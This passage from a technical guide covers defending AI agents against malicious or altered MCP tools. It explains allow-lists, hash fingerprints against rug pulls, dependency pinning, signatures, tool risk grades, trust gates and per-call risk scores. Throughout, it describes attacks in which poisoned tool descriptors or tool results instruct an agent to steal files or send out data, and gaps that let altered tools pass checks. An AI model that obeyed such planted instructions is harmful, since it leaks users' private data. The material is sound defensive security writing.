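An allow-list controls which tools an agent can use, but not whether a particular call serves the user. Under the example policy, the gateway would let `read_file` open a private key as well as the meeting notes, because both calls use the same tool name. The gateway would ask the user to approve an email, but the user might miss a wrong address.

Some harm comes only from a combination of permitted calls, as in Microsoft's invoice scenario. In April 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that its Agent Governance Toolkit checked each call separately and could not yet detect harmful sequences.

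An allow-list is still worth having, partly because it does not rely on the model's judgement. Microsoft tested an agent restrained only by written safety instructions, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones. The agent broke the rules in more than a quarter of the adversarial cases. This was a small internal test by a company promoting its own toolkit, and it does not show how many of those failures an allow-list would have prevented. But if software outside the model refuses calls to unlisted tools, the model cannot use one even if it has been manipulated into trying. Microsoft also found that the check added less than a millisecond per call for typical rules, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

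An allow-list can also block malicious tools that nobody has yet identified. VirusTotal missed nearly all such tools in Hu and colleagues' test, but a host with a strict allow-list would have blocked any unapproved ones. An allow-list also makes inspection more manageable, since reviewers can check only the few dozen servers that staff need instead of the thousands in public registries.

An allow-list also helps when an approved tool turns out to be malicious. Deleting postmark-mcp from npm did not disable installed copies, but an organisation with a central list could have blocked the tool on every managed machine by removing its entry. The change would have taken time to reach those machines. Copilot refreshes its settings hourly, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), and AWS says its downloaded list typically refreshes every 24 hours. For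 emergencies, Microsoft's internal system has switches in both the host and the gateway that cut off a server directly.

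## Checking that an approved tool has not changed

An allow-list entry records the approval of a tool as it was when someone reviewed it. The tool's author can later rewrite the descriptor, publish new code or move the server to another machine, and the entry will often still match. An organisation can easily detect changes to the descriptor. Changes to code are harder to control, and on a remote server they may be impossible to detect.

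### How a fingerprint works

Fingerprints are cryptographic hashes: the same text always gives the same short code, and in practice any edit gives a different one. MCP itself has no such check. As ReversingLabs, a software security company, points out, the protocol has no content hash and does not make the client keep a copy of what the user approved. The host or a gateway therefore has to add the check, in four steps:

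1. Put the descriptor in a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and its spacing made uniform, so that the same descriptor always produces the same hash.
2. Compute one hash of the description and another of the input schema.
3. When a reviewer approves the tool, store both hashes with the names of the tool and its server.
4. Each time the host loads the tool, repeat the first two steps and compare the results with the stored hashes. If either hash differs, hold the tool for review.

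Holding a tool means treating it like an unlisted one, so the host refuses calls to it and keeps its new descriptor out of the model's context.

Suppose the author of the file reader changes one word of its description, so that "a file in an allowed folder" becomes "a file in a permitted folder" (with "an" corrected to "a"). The record might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
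                    At approval    At the next load
Description hash    7c1e...        b04f...             different
Schema hash         52d9...        52d9...             same
```

The edit is harmless, but a reviewer cannot tell that from the hashes, because a small edit changes a hash as thoroughly as a complete rewrite does. The host should therefore also store the approved text, so that the reviewer can compare the old and new wording. For this edit, the comparison would take a few seconds.

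Mistakes in the first step cause false alarms. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared a scanner's stored hashes with current text from the official MCP registry and at first found 781 mismatches, 34 of them false because the scanner had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the comparison program had not. Using the same code for both hashes prevents this. The standard form should also keep everything that could affect the model, including invisible characters.

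Microsoft's draft gateway specification stores two hashes of this kind for each tool. The schema hash covers argument descriptions, but neither hash covers annotations. If a server began to label a tool as read-only, both hashes would stay the same, and a host that relies on the label might stop asking the user to confirm calls. Hashing the whole descriptor as well would detect this change.

### If the first version was already bad

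A fingerprint shows only whether a tool has changed since the fingerprint was stored. If the tool was already malicious then, it will pass every later check as long as it stays the same. Someone who first installed the fake Paperclip skills after 11 July, when the attacker added the malicious instructions, would have stored the fingerprint of the malicious version.

Storing whatever the host receives first is known as trust on first use. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) recommends it for server addresses and packages until registries offer something better, and it protects users whose first copy was not malicious. It is safer to store the fingerprint of the exact copy a reviewer examined, once the inspection is complete.

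The drift check in Microsoft's specification compares a server's current tools with a stored baseline, and it uses trust on first use. If it has no baseline for a server, it stores the current tools as the baseline and reports that nothing has changed. The specification requires the same response when the comparison fails. An operator who lost the stored baselines could accept an altered tool without warning. Reviewing the tools whenever a baseline is missing would avoid this.

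### Two ratings for the same edit

Microsoft's specification contains a second check for the same kind of change, and the two checks rate its severity differently. The rug-pull check compares a tool's hashes with its stored fingerprint and must rate any difference "critical". The drift check compares descriptors field by field and must rate a changed description "info", its lowest level.

| Change | Rug-pull check | Drift check |
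|---|---|---|
| Description reworded | Critical | Info |
| Text about an argument reworded | Critical | No rating |
| Optional argument added | Critical | Warning |
| Required argument added | Critical | Critical |
| Tool added | No earlier fingerprint to compare | Warning |
| Tool removed | Nothing to compare | Critical |

After the one-word edit to the file reader, the rug-pull check would issue a critical alert that the tool's description or schema had changed. The drift check would report that drift had occurred, with one informational alert. The report's counts of critical and warning alerts would both be zero, so a dashboard that displayed only those counts would show nothing unusual.

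Both operators would see the same ratings if the new description contained an instruction to steal files. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the malicious update changed only the description for the model, so the drift check would have rated it as informational.

An agent's behaviour depends on a tool's documentation, so the rug-pull check is the better guide to security, although it gives a corrected typo the same rating as a theft. The drift check's ratings suit ordinary software, where removing a function breaks the programs that use it and rewording its documentation does not. The specification requires compliant software to include both checks, so an operator may receive two contradictory ratings for one edit. Until Microsoft resolves the conflict, it is safer to act on the higher rating.

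After the rug-pull check finds a mismatch, the software must "update the stored fingerprint version", which could mean increasing a counter or replacing the approved hashes with the new ones. If a developer replaced the hashes, the next check would compare the altered tool with itself and find no difference, so an operator who missed the first alert would not get another. The approved fingerprint should change only when a reviewer accepts the new descriptor.

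### How many changes to expect

Holding every changed tool is practical only if changes are fairly rare. Bharti followed the official MCP registry for 89 days, during which 19,099 servers appeared in it. About three quarters of the servers observed at least ten times never changed their entries. On average, 11.9% of servers changed their entry within 30 days, and 3.3% changed the description.

Kraishan's census of the same registry gives a rate of change close to Bharti's when all servers are counted. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one published version, and 51.1% of those had changed their description, packages or web addresses. That is about 21% of all servers.

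At Bharti's average rate, an organisation with 50 approved servers would see about six changed entries a month, which a reviewer could easily handle. This is only a rough guide, because the registry stores descriptions of up to 100 characters and no tool descriptors, so neither study could measure how often tool descriptors change.

Most changes are probably innocent. Kraishan also scanned source code from 14,353 servers and found no obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions, although the scan would have missed well-disguised ones. A reviewer who sees harmless edits month after month may start approving them without reading them, which is another reason to show exactly which words changed.

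Bharti recommends rechecking a tool's description whenever its hash changes, with a periodic sweep of the whole catalogue, rather than rechecking only the tools that change most often. When Bharti ranked servers by their past changes, the top 5% included only about a fifth of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed. The ranking also could not include servers that had not yet joined the registry.

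### A pinned server with changing dependencies

A fingerprint of a tool's descriptor does not show whether the tool's code has changed. For a local server, the usual way to control code is pinning, which means fixing the tool to one exact version. But even when the configuration names a version, the packages that the server depends on may still change.

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found this problem in the company's own lab. An MCP server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release and nobody had edited it. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, a library for handling login tokens and the MCP development kit.

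The AI coding assistants on the workstation ran each server through `uvx`, a launcher that runs Python packages much as `npx` runs the file reader. Each entry specified an exact release, version or commit (a saved state of the source code). But for one community server, the launcher used the package's general list of dependencies and ignored the project's lock file, so it chose versions of about 60 packages afresh from the Python Package Index whenever it rebuilt the server's environment.

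A lock file records the exact version of every package a program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. A hash-pinned lock file also records a hash of each package, so that the installer can reject a file whose contents differ. The difference is easiest to see with an invented package:

```
Dependency list    web-library, any version from 4.0 up to 6.0
Lock file          web-library, version 5.3.2, with the hash 91ab...
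```

With only the dependency list, the installer may choose a different release each time. Narrowing the range of allowed versions gives limited protection. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that attackers on npm published malicious code as patch releases, the smallest kind of update, which even a narrow range would have allowed. Stacklok, which sells software for running MCP servers, advises maintainers to store the lock file with the source code. This protects users only if their installer reads the lock file.

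Corelight's assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly reusing a cached copy of its environment. The cache held 19 builds of the same release, so the assistant had rebuilt the environment about once every couple of days. Each rebuild could have picked up a hijacked package, and some hijacked packages are available for only minutes or hours. The damage could have been large, because the servers on this workstation had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in a week.

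Lagermann then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build (the packaging of a server with everything it needs to run). The risks differ, because a server that fetches packages only at installation might stay the same for months. The 35 servers were not a random sample, so the result shows that the problem is common in some well-known catalogues, but not how common it is among all servers. Lagermann also said that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server, but he did not say how many administrators he had spoken to.

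Corelight also tested a remedy on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a hash-pinned lock file, launched the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and each server's list of installed packages always matched the list from installation day. The test was short, but one would expect this result when the launch process fetches no new code.

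The study shows that new code arrived without review. It does not establish that the code did harm, and Zorz does not report that any of the changed packages was malicious. After Lagermann notified the maintainers and catalogues, one company that hosts an exchange for AI agents added the problem to its security reviews, and another vendor began repackaging its server.

### The cost of freezing code

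Freezing a server also keeps its flaws. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day.

Flaws in an abandoned server may never be fixed. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install deprecated servers that appeared in their training data, including some with high-severity flaws. Pinning such a server to its last version prevents unexpected changes but does not make it safe, so a reviewer should look for a maintained replacement.

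The organisation has to decide how quickly to accept updates to maintained servers. Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice. He checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night, and if he finds one, he publishes an update the next morning with a list of changes. A short delay is reasonable for routine updates, because other people may discover a hijacked release first. Waiting one day would have avoided both malicious Python packages in the Paperclip campaign, but not the skills, which stayed available for weeks.

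Docker pins the packaged MCP servers in its catalogue to particular commits and treats each update as a separate proposal. Two AI coding agents examine the new code and label its risk, and a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that malicious code might mislead the reviewing agents. An organisation that publishes its own list of servers can distribute an accepted update centrally. According to AWS, the organisation's list can specify a version for each server, and changing that version relaunches the server on developers' machines with the new code.

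### What a signature proves

A fingerprint can show that a descriptor has changed, but not who changed it. Digital signatures can help, because a tool's provider signs the descriptor with a private key that only the provider should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed extending MCP so that providers sign a definition of each tool, containing its descriptor, version number and required permissions. The host rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. If the signature is valid, the host asks the user to approve the tool again when the version is new or the content has changed under the same version number. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, recommends checking signatures both when the host loads a tool and when the agent calls it.

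A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's key signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since. Checking signatures would stop an impostor from passing off a tool as Postmark's if the host already had Postmark's genuine public key and required a signature that matched it. Otherwise, the impostor could sign the tool with their own key.

A signature does not prove that a tool is safe. A malicious provider can sign a malicious tool, and so can an attacker who takes over an honest provider's account. Endor Labs' *pyxcp 0.31.1 Malware* describes how an attacker hijacked a maintainer's account on the Python Package Index and published a validly signed release that delivered malware when a program loaded it.

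The scheme also needs many providers and hosts to adopt it, and someone has to distribute the public keys and replace stolen ones. Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but did not measure how well the scheme works in practice. They acknowledge that frequent approval requests could burden users.

### Changed code behind the same descriptor

A hash or signature can reveal changes only to the material it covers. If the operator of a remote server replaces the code but not the descriptor, the hashes will match and the old signature will still be valid.

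Bhatt and colleagues try to reduce this gap by including a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the inputs it accepts and the outputs it returns. A change to the contract would then require a new signature. But the tool's code can do something extra without changing the contract. In the paper's example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool starts to search the user's documents and upload some of them while keeping its version number. If the tool still accepted the same inputs and returned the same outputs, its contract would not change.

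An organisation can check a local server by hashing its installed files, but it can only observe a remote server from outside. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to check a remote server. When a reviewer approves a tool, their software records the tool's answers to a set of test calls. It later sends a secret selection of the same calls and compares the new answers with the old ones.

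They first measured how stable real tools are by recording the answers of 59 tools on 16 MCP servers and repeating the calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers by more than their normal variation, although the servers' version numbers stayed the same. None of these changes was evidence of malice. Three of the tools reported the weather, so their answers were supposed to change. A fourth recommended documentation pages, and its answers drifted until they had nothing in common with the originals by day 55. The researchers traced this drift to the online service behind the tool but did not find out why it happened. The last three tools changed after a reinstallation that probably brought in a different version of a dependency, as happened in Corelight's lab.

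The team then tested an agent on 16 tasks with tools that had kept their descriptors but sometimes returned wrong values. The agent received wrong values in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The benchmark scored every task as a success in both conditions, so a user might not have noticed the errors.

One check of a tool's answers in this test could take up to 512 calls, and a tool that changes data needs a separate test copy so that the calls do no damage. More seriously, the method cannot detect a tool that gives the right answer and also sends the user's data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did. Checking answers is therefore a useful addition for tools whose answers matter, but it can't establish that a remote operator is still honest.

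Even an honest change in code can affect security. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two releases of GitHub's MCP server. When a call to create a code repository gave only its name, version 1.3 made the repository public and version 1.4 made it private. A fingerprint would have revealed this change because the descriptors differed, but the paper also found releases of other software that had different effects despite matching descriptors. Returning to an older version can also be risky. An administrator who went back from 1.4 to 1.3 to fix an unrelated problem could cause the agent to publish code that 1.4 would have kept private.

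### Deciding which changes need review

A reasonable rule is to require a review whenever a change affects what the model reads, what code runs, what the tool can access or who controls it. The type of change then determines how much the reviewer has to do.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only spacing or field order, which the standard form removes | Load the tool |
| A tool disappeared and nothing else changed | Tell the agent's owner, but do not require a security review |
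| Text that the model reads, or an annotation | Hold the tool and compare the old and new versions |
| An added tool or argument, or a changed type or default value | Hold the tool and review what it can now do or receive |
| The version of the server or a dependency, including a return to an older one | Keep running the approved version while someone reviews the differences |
| The publisher, signing key, web address or permissions | Hold the tool and repeat the full inspection |
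| Answers to test calls, with no announced update | Hold the tool until someone finds out why |

The rule treats a removed tool as less urgent than Microsoft's drift check does, because losing a tool may disrupt the agent's work but gives the server no new power.

Kraishan found that 370 servers in the official registry had moved to a different host while keeping their names. Most of these moves were probably routine, but people who had already installed the servers received no notice. Kraishan recommends that clients ask users for consent again when a server moves. This would not detect a new owner who had bought the server's expired domain, because the address would stay the same.

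An update often changes several things at once. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which classifies how MCP servers evolve, includes updates that both reword a tool's description and add an optional argument. The reviewer should judge such an update by its most serious change and read the new description and argument together. A "context" argument might look harmless alone, but not if the new description contains an instruction to fill it with the user's messages.

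An administrator should usually make these decisions once for the whole organisation, because individual users would see the same request many times and have less information to judge it with. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, waiting for a full review may be riskier than installing it. The administrator can then disable the tool until the review is finished or, if people cannot work without it, install the fix after a quick check and finish the review later.

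## Scoring how dangerous a tool is

An allow-list gives every approved tool the same status, and a fingerprint shows only that a tool's descriptor has not changed. An organisation may rightly approve both a file reader and a tool that transfers money, but it will want much tighter control over the second. A risk score can express that difference, provided everyone knows what the score measures.

### Three meanings of a score

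Products use "risk score" and "trust score" for three different numbers. One rates a tool by the harm it could do. Another rates the agent that wants to use the tool, usually by its past behaviour. A third rates a single call, based on the user's request, the arguments and what has happened so far. The same action can look dangerous on one score and safe on another, as when a well-behaved agent uses a powerful tool for something harmless. A high number is also bad in a risk score but good in a trust score.

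*STARS* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) distinguishes capability risk, the danger of what a tool can do in general, from activation risk, the danger of one particular call. A tool that runs shell commands has the same capability risk whether the agent uses it to list files or to send passwords to a stranger, but the second call has a far higher activation risk. A tool's score normally measures capability risk, because a reviewer can estimate it before anyone uses the tool.

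### Grading a tool

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, grade tools by whether the user can reverse the action, whether anyone outside can see its effects, and whether it transfers anything of value.

| Grade | Kind of tool | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reads or checks something and affects only the agent's own work | Searching email, reading a file |
| Medium | Changes the user's data reversibly, or can do only limited damage | Creating a draft, moving a file |
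| High | Does something irreversible or visible to outsiders, or transfers value | Sending an email, deleting a file, making a payment |

Two people graded the tools in the study independently and sometimes disagreed. They were unsure whether creating a draft was low or medium risk, and whether a calendar tool was high risk if it could move a legal deadline. In each case the researchers chose the higher grade, which at worst adds an unneeded authorisation step, because a grade that was too low could give an agent a dangerous tool without permission.

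These criteria cover what a tool changes and ignore what it reads. The file reader would get the lowest grade even if its folder held medical records. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale on which access to sensitive data is enough to put a tool at level 3. This scale suits malicious tools better, since most of the known thefts involved reading something private.

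In *SafeToolBench*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each tool in advance for the sensitivity of its inputs, the type of operation and how widely the damage could spread. Their software stores these scores, then adds separate scores for the user's instruction and each call. With all the scores, GPT-4o, now an old model, identified 83.0% of risky instructions involving several applications and 80.7% of those involving one. Without the tool scores, it identified 72.4% and 61.7%. All the test instructions were risky, so the test did not measure how many harmless requests the method would block.

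### Choosing a safer route

Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which Iyer and Babu introduced in June 2026, uses grades to decide which tools the model can see at each step. Every tool has a "contract" that lists what it needs, what it produces, its risk grade and any authorisation it requires. A planner searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal with the lowest score:

```
score = total cost of the tools + λ × total of their risk penalties

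Penalties:  low 0    medium 1    high 4
```

In the experiments, each tool used adds 1 to the first term, so that term is the number of steps. The organisation chooses λ (lambda), which sets how many extra steps the planner will take to avoid risk.

Suppose a user wants the tables from a confidential PDF as plain text. One tool does this in a single step by uploading the file to an outside service, which makes it high risk. Alternatively, three low-risk tools on the user's machine can open the file, extract its text and arrange the tables. The scores depend on λ:

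```
                       λ = 0    λ = 0.25    λ = 2
Upload tool              1         2          9
Three local tools        3         3          3
```

When λ is 0, the planner ignores risk and chooses the upload. It still chooses the upload at 0.25. The two routes tie at 0.5, which is the local route's 2 extra steps divided by the high-risk penalty of 4. Above 0.5, the planner chooses the local tools. Iyer and Babu set λ to 2 by default.

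The formula works less well when the safer route includes several medium-risk tools. At the default setting, four medium-risk steps would score 12, so the planner would choose the single high-risk tool, which scores 9. Raising λ would not help, because four medium penalties equal one high penalty whatever the value of λ.

After choosing a route, the software makes a second check. If the next tool is medium or high risk and lacks authorisation, the software hides it and looks for a trusted step that could supply the authorisation. For example, an agent asked to reply to an email cannot see the sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If no tool can supply the authorisation, the software asks for outside help and keeps the risky tool hidden.

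*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes the penalty as applying only while a tool's authorisation is missing. When two routes end with the same high-risk tool, the planner can therefore prefer the one that obtains permission first.

### What the gate achieved in tests

Iyer and Babu tested the method with 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. In 240 trials, text returned by a tool contained an instruction to misuse a high-risk tool. The "agent" was a simple program that followed the instruction whenever that tool was visible to it, so the results measure only the effect of hiding tools.

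| Tools the agent could see | Average number of medium- and high-risk tools visible | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that step | 1.51 | 75% |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

All five methods completed all 182 ordinary tasks. The researchers then tested the last two methods against the same attacks with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. The results were again 25% and 0% for every model. The gate used about 17% more tokens because it sometimes added a step to get authorisation.

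Much of this result follows from the design, since an agent cannot call a tool that the host hides from it, provided the host also refuses calls to hidden tools. The 25% figure is also weak evidence of how real agents behave, because it matches the share of attack tasks, 20 out of 80, in which the researchers had included a dangerous shortcut. They wrote the tasks, grades and attacks themselves and did not use an independent benchmark.

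Attacks failed at every value of λ, so the protection came from the authorisation check. λ affected whether the agent could finish its work. At λ = 0.5, the planner chose shortcuts that the check blocked, and 11% of the tasks failed. An organisation that copied the formula without the check would therefore lose this protection. The check also depends on where the authorisation comes from. When the researchers let malicious text supply the authorisation, the attack success rate returned to 25%.

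### Subtracting risk from relevance

A host with hundreds of tools may use a retrieval system to select a few for each request. These systems normally rank tools by relevance alone, and a tool that deletes files can look highly relevant to a question about files. In August 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a ranking that also considers risk:

```
score = relevance − λ × risk
```

Relevance and risk both range from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks about a hotel booking and the system gives a cancellation tool a relevance of 0.82 and a risk of 0.75, while a viewing tool has a relevance of 0.78 and no risk. By relevance alone, the cancellation tool ranks first. With λ at 0.1, the value the researchers chose, its score falls to 0.745 and the viewing tool overtakes it. (These scores are invented, and the scale differs from the one in Risk-Aware Causal Gating, so the two values of λ are not comparable.)

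The researchers trained small models to predict relevance and risk, then tested them on 1,000 requests from UltraTool, a collection of 2,032 tools. They counted a tool as risky if it was labelled level 3 or higher. The strictest version normally allows only one risky tool in each list of five. It also limits tools with broad permissions, removes near-duplicates and adjusts scores using links between related tools.

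| Ranking method | Risky tools among the five selected | Same share when the task needed no risky tool | Tasks needing a risky tool for which the list included a suitable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 18.8% | 2.6% | 66.0% |
| Relevance minus risk | 13.8% | 1.5% | 50.6% |
| Strictest version | 7.3% | 1.0% | 39.7% |

Subtracting risk barely affected the overall quality of the ranking, which fell from 0.558 to 0.551 on a standard measure with a maximum of 1. The strictest version scored 0.522. But the loss was substantial for tasks that needed a risky tool. The chance that the list included a suitable one fell from about two thirds to a half, and to two fifths with the strictest version.

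Most of the reduction in risky tools also came from those tasks, because when no risky tool was needed, selecting tools by relevance alone had already excluded nearly all of them. The method therefore suits an agent that mainly looks things up better than one whose job is to send, delete or pay. For the second kind, showing the necessary tool and requiring approval before each call would be more useful.

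Leaving a tool out of the list also keeps its descriptor, which could be poisoned, out of the model's context. But the ranking penalises tools for risky functions regardless of who wrote them, so the calculator that redirected emails in Invariant Labs' experiment would probably have received little or no penalty. Li and colleagues measured only which tools appeared in the lists and did not test malicious tools.

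### Microsoft's trust gate

Microsoft's gateway specification also describes a trust gate, which scores the agent making the call. Each tool has a minimum trust score from 0 to 1,000, set to 300 by default, and the server must refuse calls from agents that score below it. The agent may also need a particular permission. In the specification's example, a database tool accepts a call from an agent that scores 500 and has permission to use every tool, but rejects one from an agent with the same score and no permission.

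Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* calculates the agent's score from four components, each out of 1,000:

```
trust score = 0.35 × compliance with policy
            + 0.25 × success at tasks
            + 0.25 × absence of unusual behaviour
            + 0.15 × state of its identity and credentials
```

A newly registered agent starts with a score of 600 if it has a verified sponsor and 450 if it has no sponsor. Both scores are high enough to pass the default gate before the agent has done any work. An agent that Microsoft's software discovers running without registration starts at 200, which is too low to pass.

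The default is also lenient towards agents that break rules. Each policy violation takes 50 points off the compliance component, so 20 violations would reduce it from 1,000 to 0. If the other three components were perfect, the agent's total would be 650, more than twice the default minimum. The formula alone would not keep the agent out, though in practice unusual behaviour might lower another component or trigger a suspension.

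Administrators should therefore set a minimum for each tool. For sending email, the guide suggests 600 in an ordinary company and 700 in a regulated industry. Administrators should also check the defaults of every component they install because, according to Microsoft, the trust server in the same toolkit defaults to 500.

The gate can protect a valuable tool from an unreliable agent, but it does not protect a user from a malicious tool, because the calculation does not include the tool's author, descriptor or code. The invoice agent in Microsoft's scenario could have had an excellent score, because it completed its tasks and used only permitted tools. The tool's minimum score does not measure safety either, because it is part of the tool's definition and a malicious author could set it low enough to admit every agent.

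*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, also attaches a trust score to an agent's identity as a measure of the agent's behaviour. An administrator who sees "trust score: 900" next to a tool call needs to know whether the number describes the agent or the tool.

### Who supplies the grades

A tool's grade is only as reliable as the information behind it. The easiest source of that information is the tool's own annotations. The Model Context Protocol defines four relevant ones, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems.

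*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers had none of these labels. Labels that are present may also be uninformative. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covered 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry. About two thirds had a label about destructive changes, but most of these were also labelled read-only, which makes the first label irrelevant. Only 12.9% of all the tools had a destructive-change label that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive.

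A third party's grade may still depend on what the tool's author wrote. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP servers, classifies more than 18,000 tools from their names, descriptions and input schemas, and presents this as going beyond self-reported annotations. This method can correct a careless or missing label, but a tool's author also writes the name, description and schema. A malicious author who describes a tool as harmless could therefore mislead both the model that uses it and the model that grades it.

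Graders can disagree about a tool even when its description is honest. Li and colleagues asked three language models to grade tools from their names and descriptions. All three gave the same level to 45.7% of the UltraTool tools, and the researchers settled the rest by taking the middle grade or reviewing the tool themselves. A human expert then graded 150 tools from the full set without seeing the results, and matched the final level for 60% of them. For nearly a quarter, the expert's grade differed by at least two levels. Most of these larger disagreements involved tools with vague descriptions of access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert graded as more dangerous. Models can also overestimate danger. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of approval for destructive actions, the models that labelled tools counted some reversible actions as destructive.

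Risk-Aware Causal Gating also depends on what a tool declares. Its first tests assumed that attackers could not alter the contracts. In their follow-up, Iyer and Babu acknowledge that no value of λ can correct false declarations.

A reviewer who has read the code can give a more reliable grade, but should consider what the program could do as well as what it is meant to do. A calculator deserves a low grade for its function, but a higher one for its access if it runs as a local server without a sandbox. The reviewer could record these grades separately. The reviewer can safely raise either grade based on the tool author's label, but should not lower one without other evidence.

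### Low-risk tools in combination

Even an accurate grade for each tool would miss the kind of danger in the invoice scenario, which came from a combination of permitted tools. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. By combining the two permitted actions, the agent could copy the customer list into a public channel. The database tool changes nothing, so a scheme that grades tools only by what they change would give it a low grade.

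Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their grades do not capture this kind of risk. The reviewer could account for it by looking for particular combinations, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out, and raising the grades of the tools involved. This would work better than adding up the grades, because ten tools that read public web pages could have a higher total than the pair that leaks the customer list. The reviewer would have to repeat the check whenever the agent gains a tool. Many useful agents need both to read private data and to send data out, so the reviewer can't always refuse a combination with a high grade.

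## Scoring each tool call and choosing when to block

An email tool has the same grade whether it sends meeting notes to a colleague or thirty invoices to a stranger. Telling these calls apart requires a score for activation risk, which is the danger of one particular call. Software computes this score just before the call runs and stops the agent if the score reaches a threshold, which someone has to set.

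Reading a skill's instructions in advance can't replace scoring each tool call, because agents run commands that aren't in the instructions. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, had an agent follow the documentation of 39 real skills in a sandbox. Only two of the 144 commands it ran appeared word for word in that documentation. About a third had a kind of effect that none of the documentation's code examples had.

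### The five signals in STARS

STARS, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, gives each tool or skill a static score for what it can do. It then gives the proposed call a second score, based on five signals that each range from 0 to 1:

- **Intent** measures risky or destructive language in the user's request.
- **Argument sensitivity** measures whether the call contains sensitive data or sends content out.
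- **Provenance** measures how untrustworthy the earlier tool results are.
- **Trajectory** measures how much risk has built up over the previous steps.
- **Taint** measures whether untrusted data is flowing into a dangerous operation, such as running code or sending a message.

The analyst in Microsoft's invoice scenario asked a routine question, so the intent signal would be low. The argument signal should be high because the call contained a summary of thirty unpaid invoices. The provenance signal might miss the attack because it covers earlier tool results, and the malicious instructions were in a tool descriptor.

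The first two signals form a base, and the other three can add to it. With the paper's default weights, rescaled so that each group adds up to 1, the formula is approximately:

```
base       = 0.68 × intent + 0.32 × argument sensitivity
context    = 0.47 × trajectory + 0.35 × provenance + 0.18 × taint
call score = base + 0.25 × gate × context
```

The gate is a number that stays low unless the tool suits the user's request. A call planted by an attacker may have little to do with that request, so the gate could weaken the score for the calls that most need blocking.

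The static score depends on the tool's permissions, risky wording in its specification and how trustworthy its source is. It cannot exceed 0.40. Permission to read files has a weight of 0.65 and permission to send email has a weight of 0.24. Iyer and Babu grade these two permissions in the opposite order.

### One call, three possible decisions

The static score and the call score have different ranges, so STARS rescales them before combining them. For each score, it sets the 5th percentile on a validation set, a group of cases reserved for tuning, to 0 and the 95th percentile to 1. Anything lower counts as 0, and anything higher counts as 1. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.1019 and 0.4019 for the static score, and 0 and 0.3202 for the call score.

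STARS then takes a weighted sum of the two and compares it with two thresholds. It allows the call if the sum is below the lower threshold and blocks it if the sum is above the higher one. If the sum is between the thresholds, STARS escalates the call, which means pausing for confirmation or a second review.

The researchers searched 2,940 combinations of weights and thresholds and picked two, using different criteria. The first, called "lenient" here, did best when they put the quality of the risk score first. The second, called "strict" here, did best when they put the resulting decisions first. Suppose a call has a static score of 0.25 and a call score of 0.20:

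```
Static score, rescaled:  (0.25 − 0.1019) / (0.4019 − 0.1019) = 0.494
Call score, rescaled:    (0.20 − 0) / (0.3202 − 0)           = 0.625

Lenient:  0.55 × 0.494 + 0.45 × 0.625 = 0.55
          escalate from 0.60, block from 0.75    →  allow

Strict:   0.35 × 0.494 + 0.65 × 0.625 = 0.58
          escalate from 0.30, block from 0.35    →  block
```

The combined scores differ by less than 0.03, so the thresholds account for nearly all of the disagreement. The paper's default settings, which use the lenient weights with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.70, would escalate this call. An administrator therefore can't tell from a score of 0.55 alone what the software will do with a call.

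The weights also prevent a tool with the lowest static score from ever triggering an alarm under the lenient policy, because even the most suspicious call adds only 0.45. Under the strict policy, a tool with the highest static score starts just below the blocking threshold of 0.35. The software therefore escalates even a call that shows no warning signs, and blocks the call if the call score adds more than a tiny amount.

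### What the two policies caught

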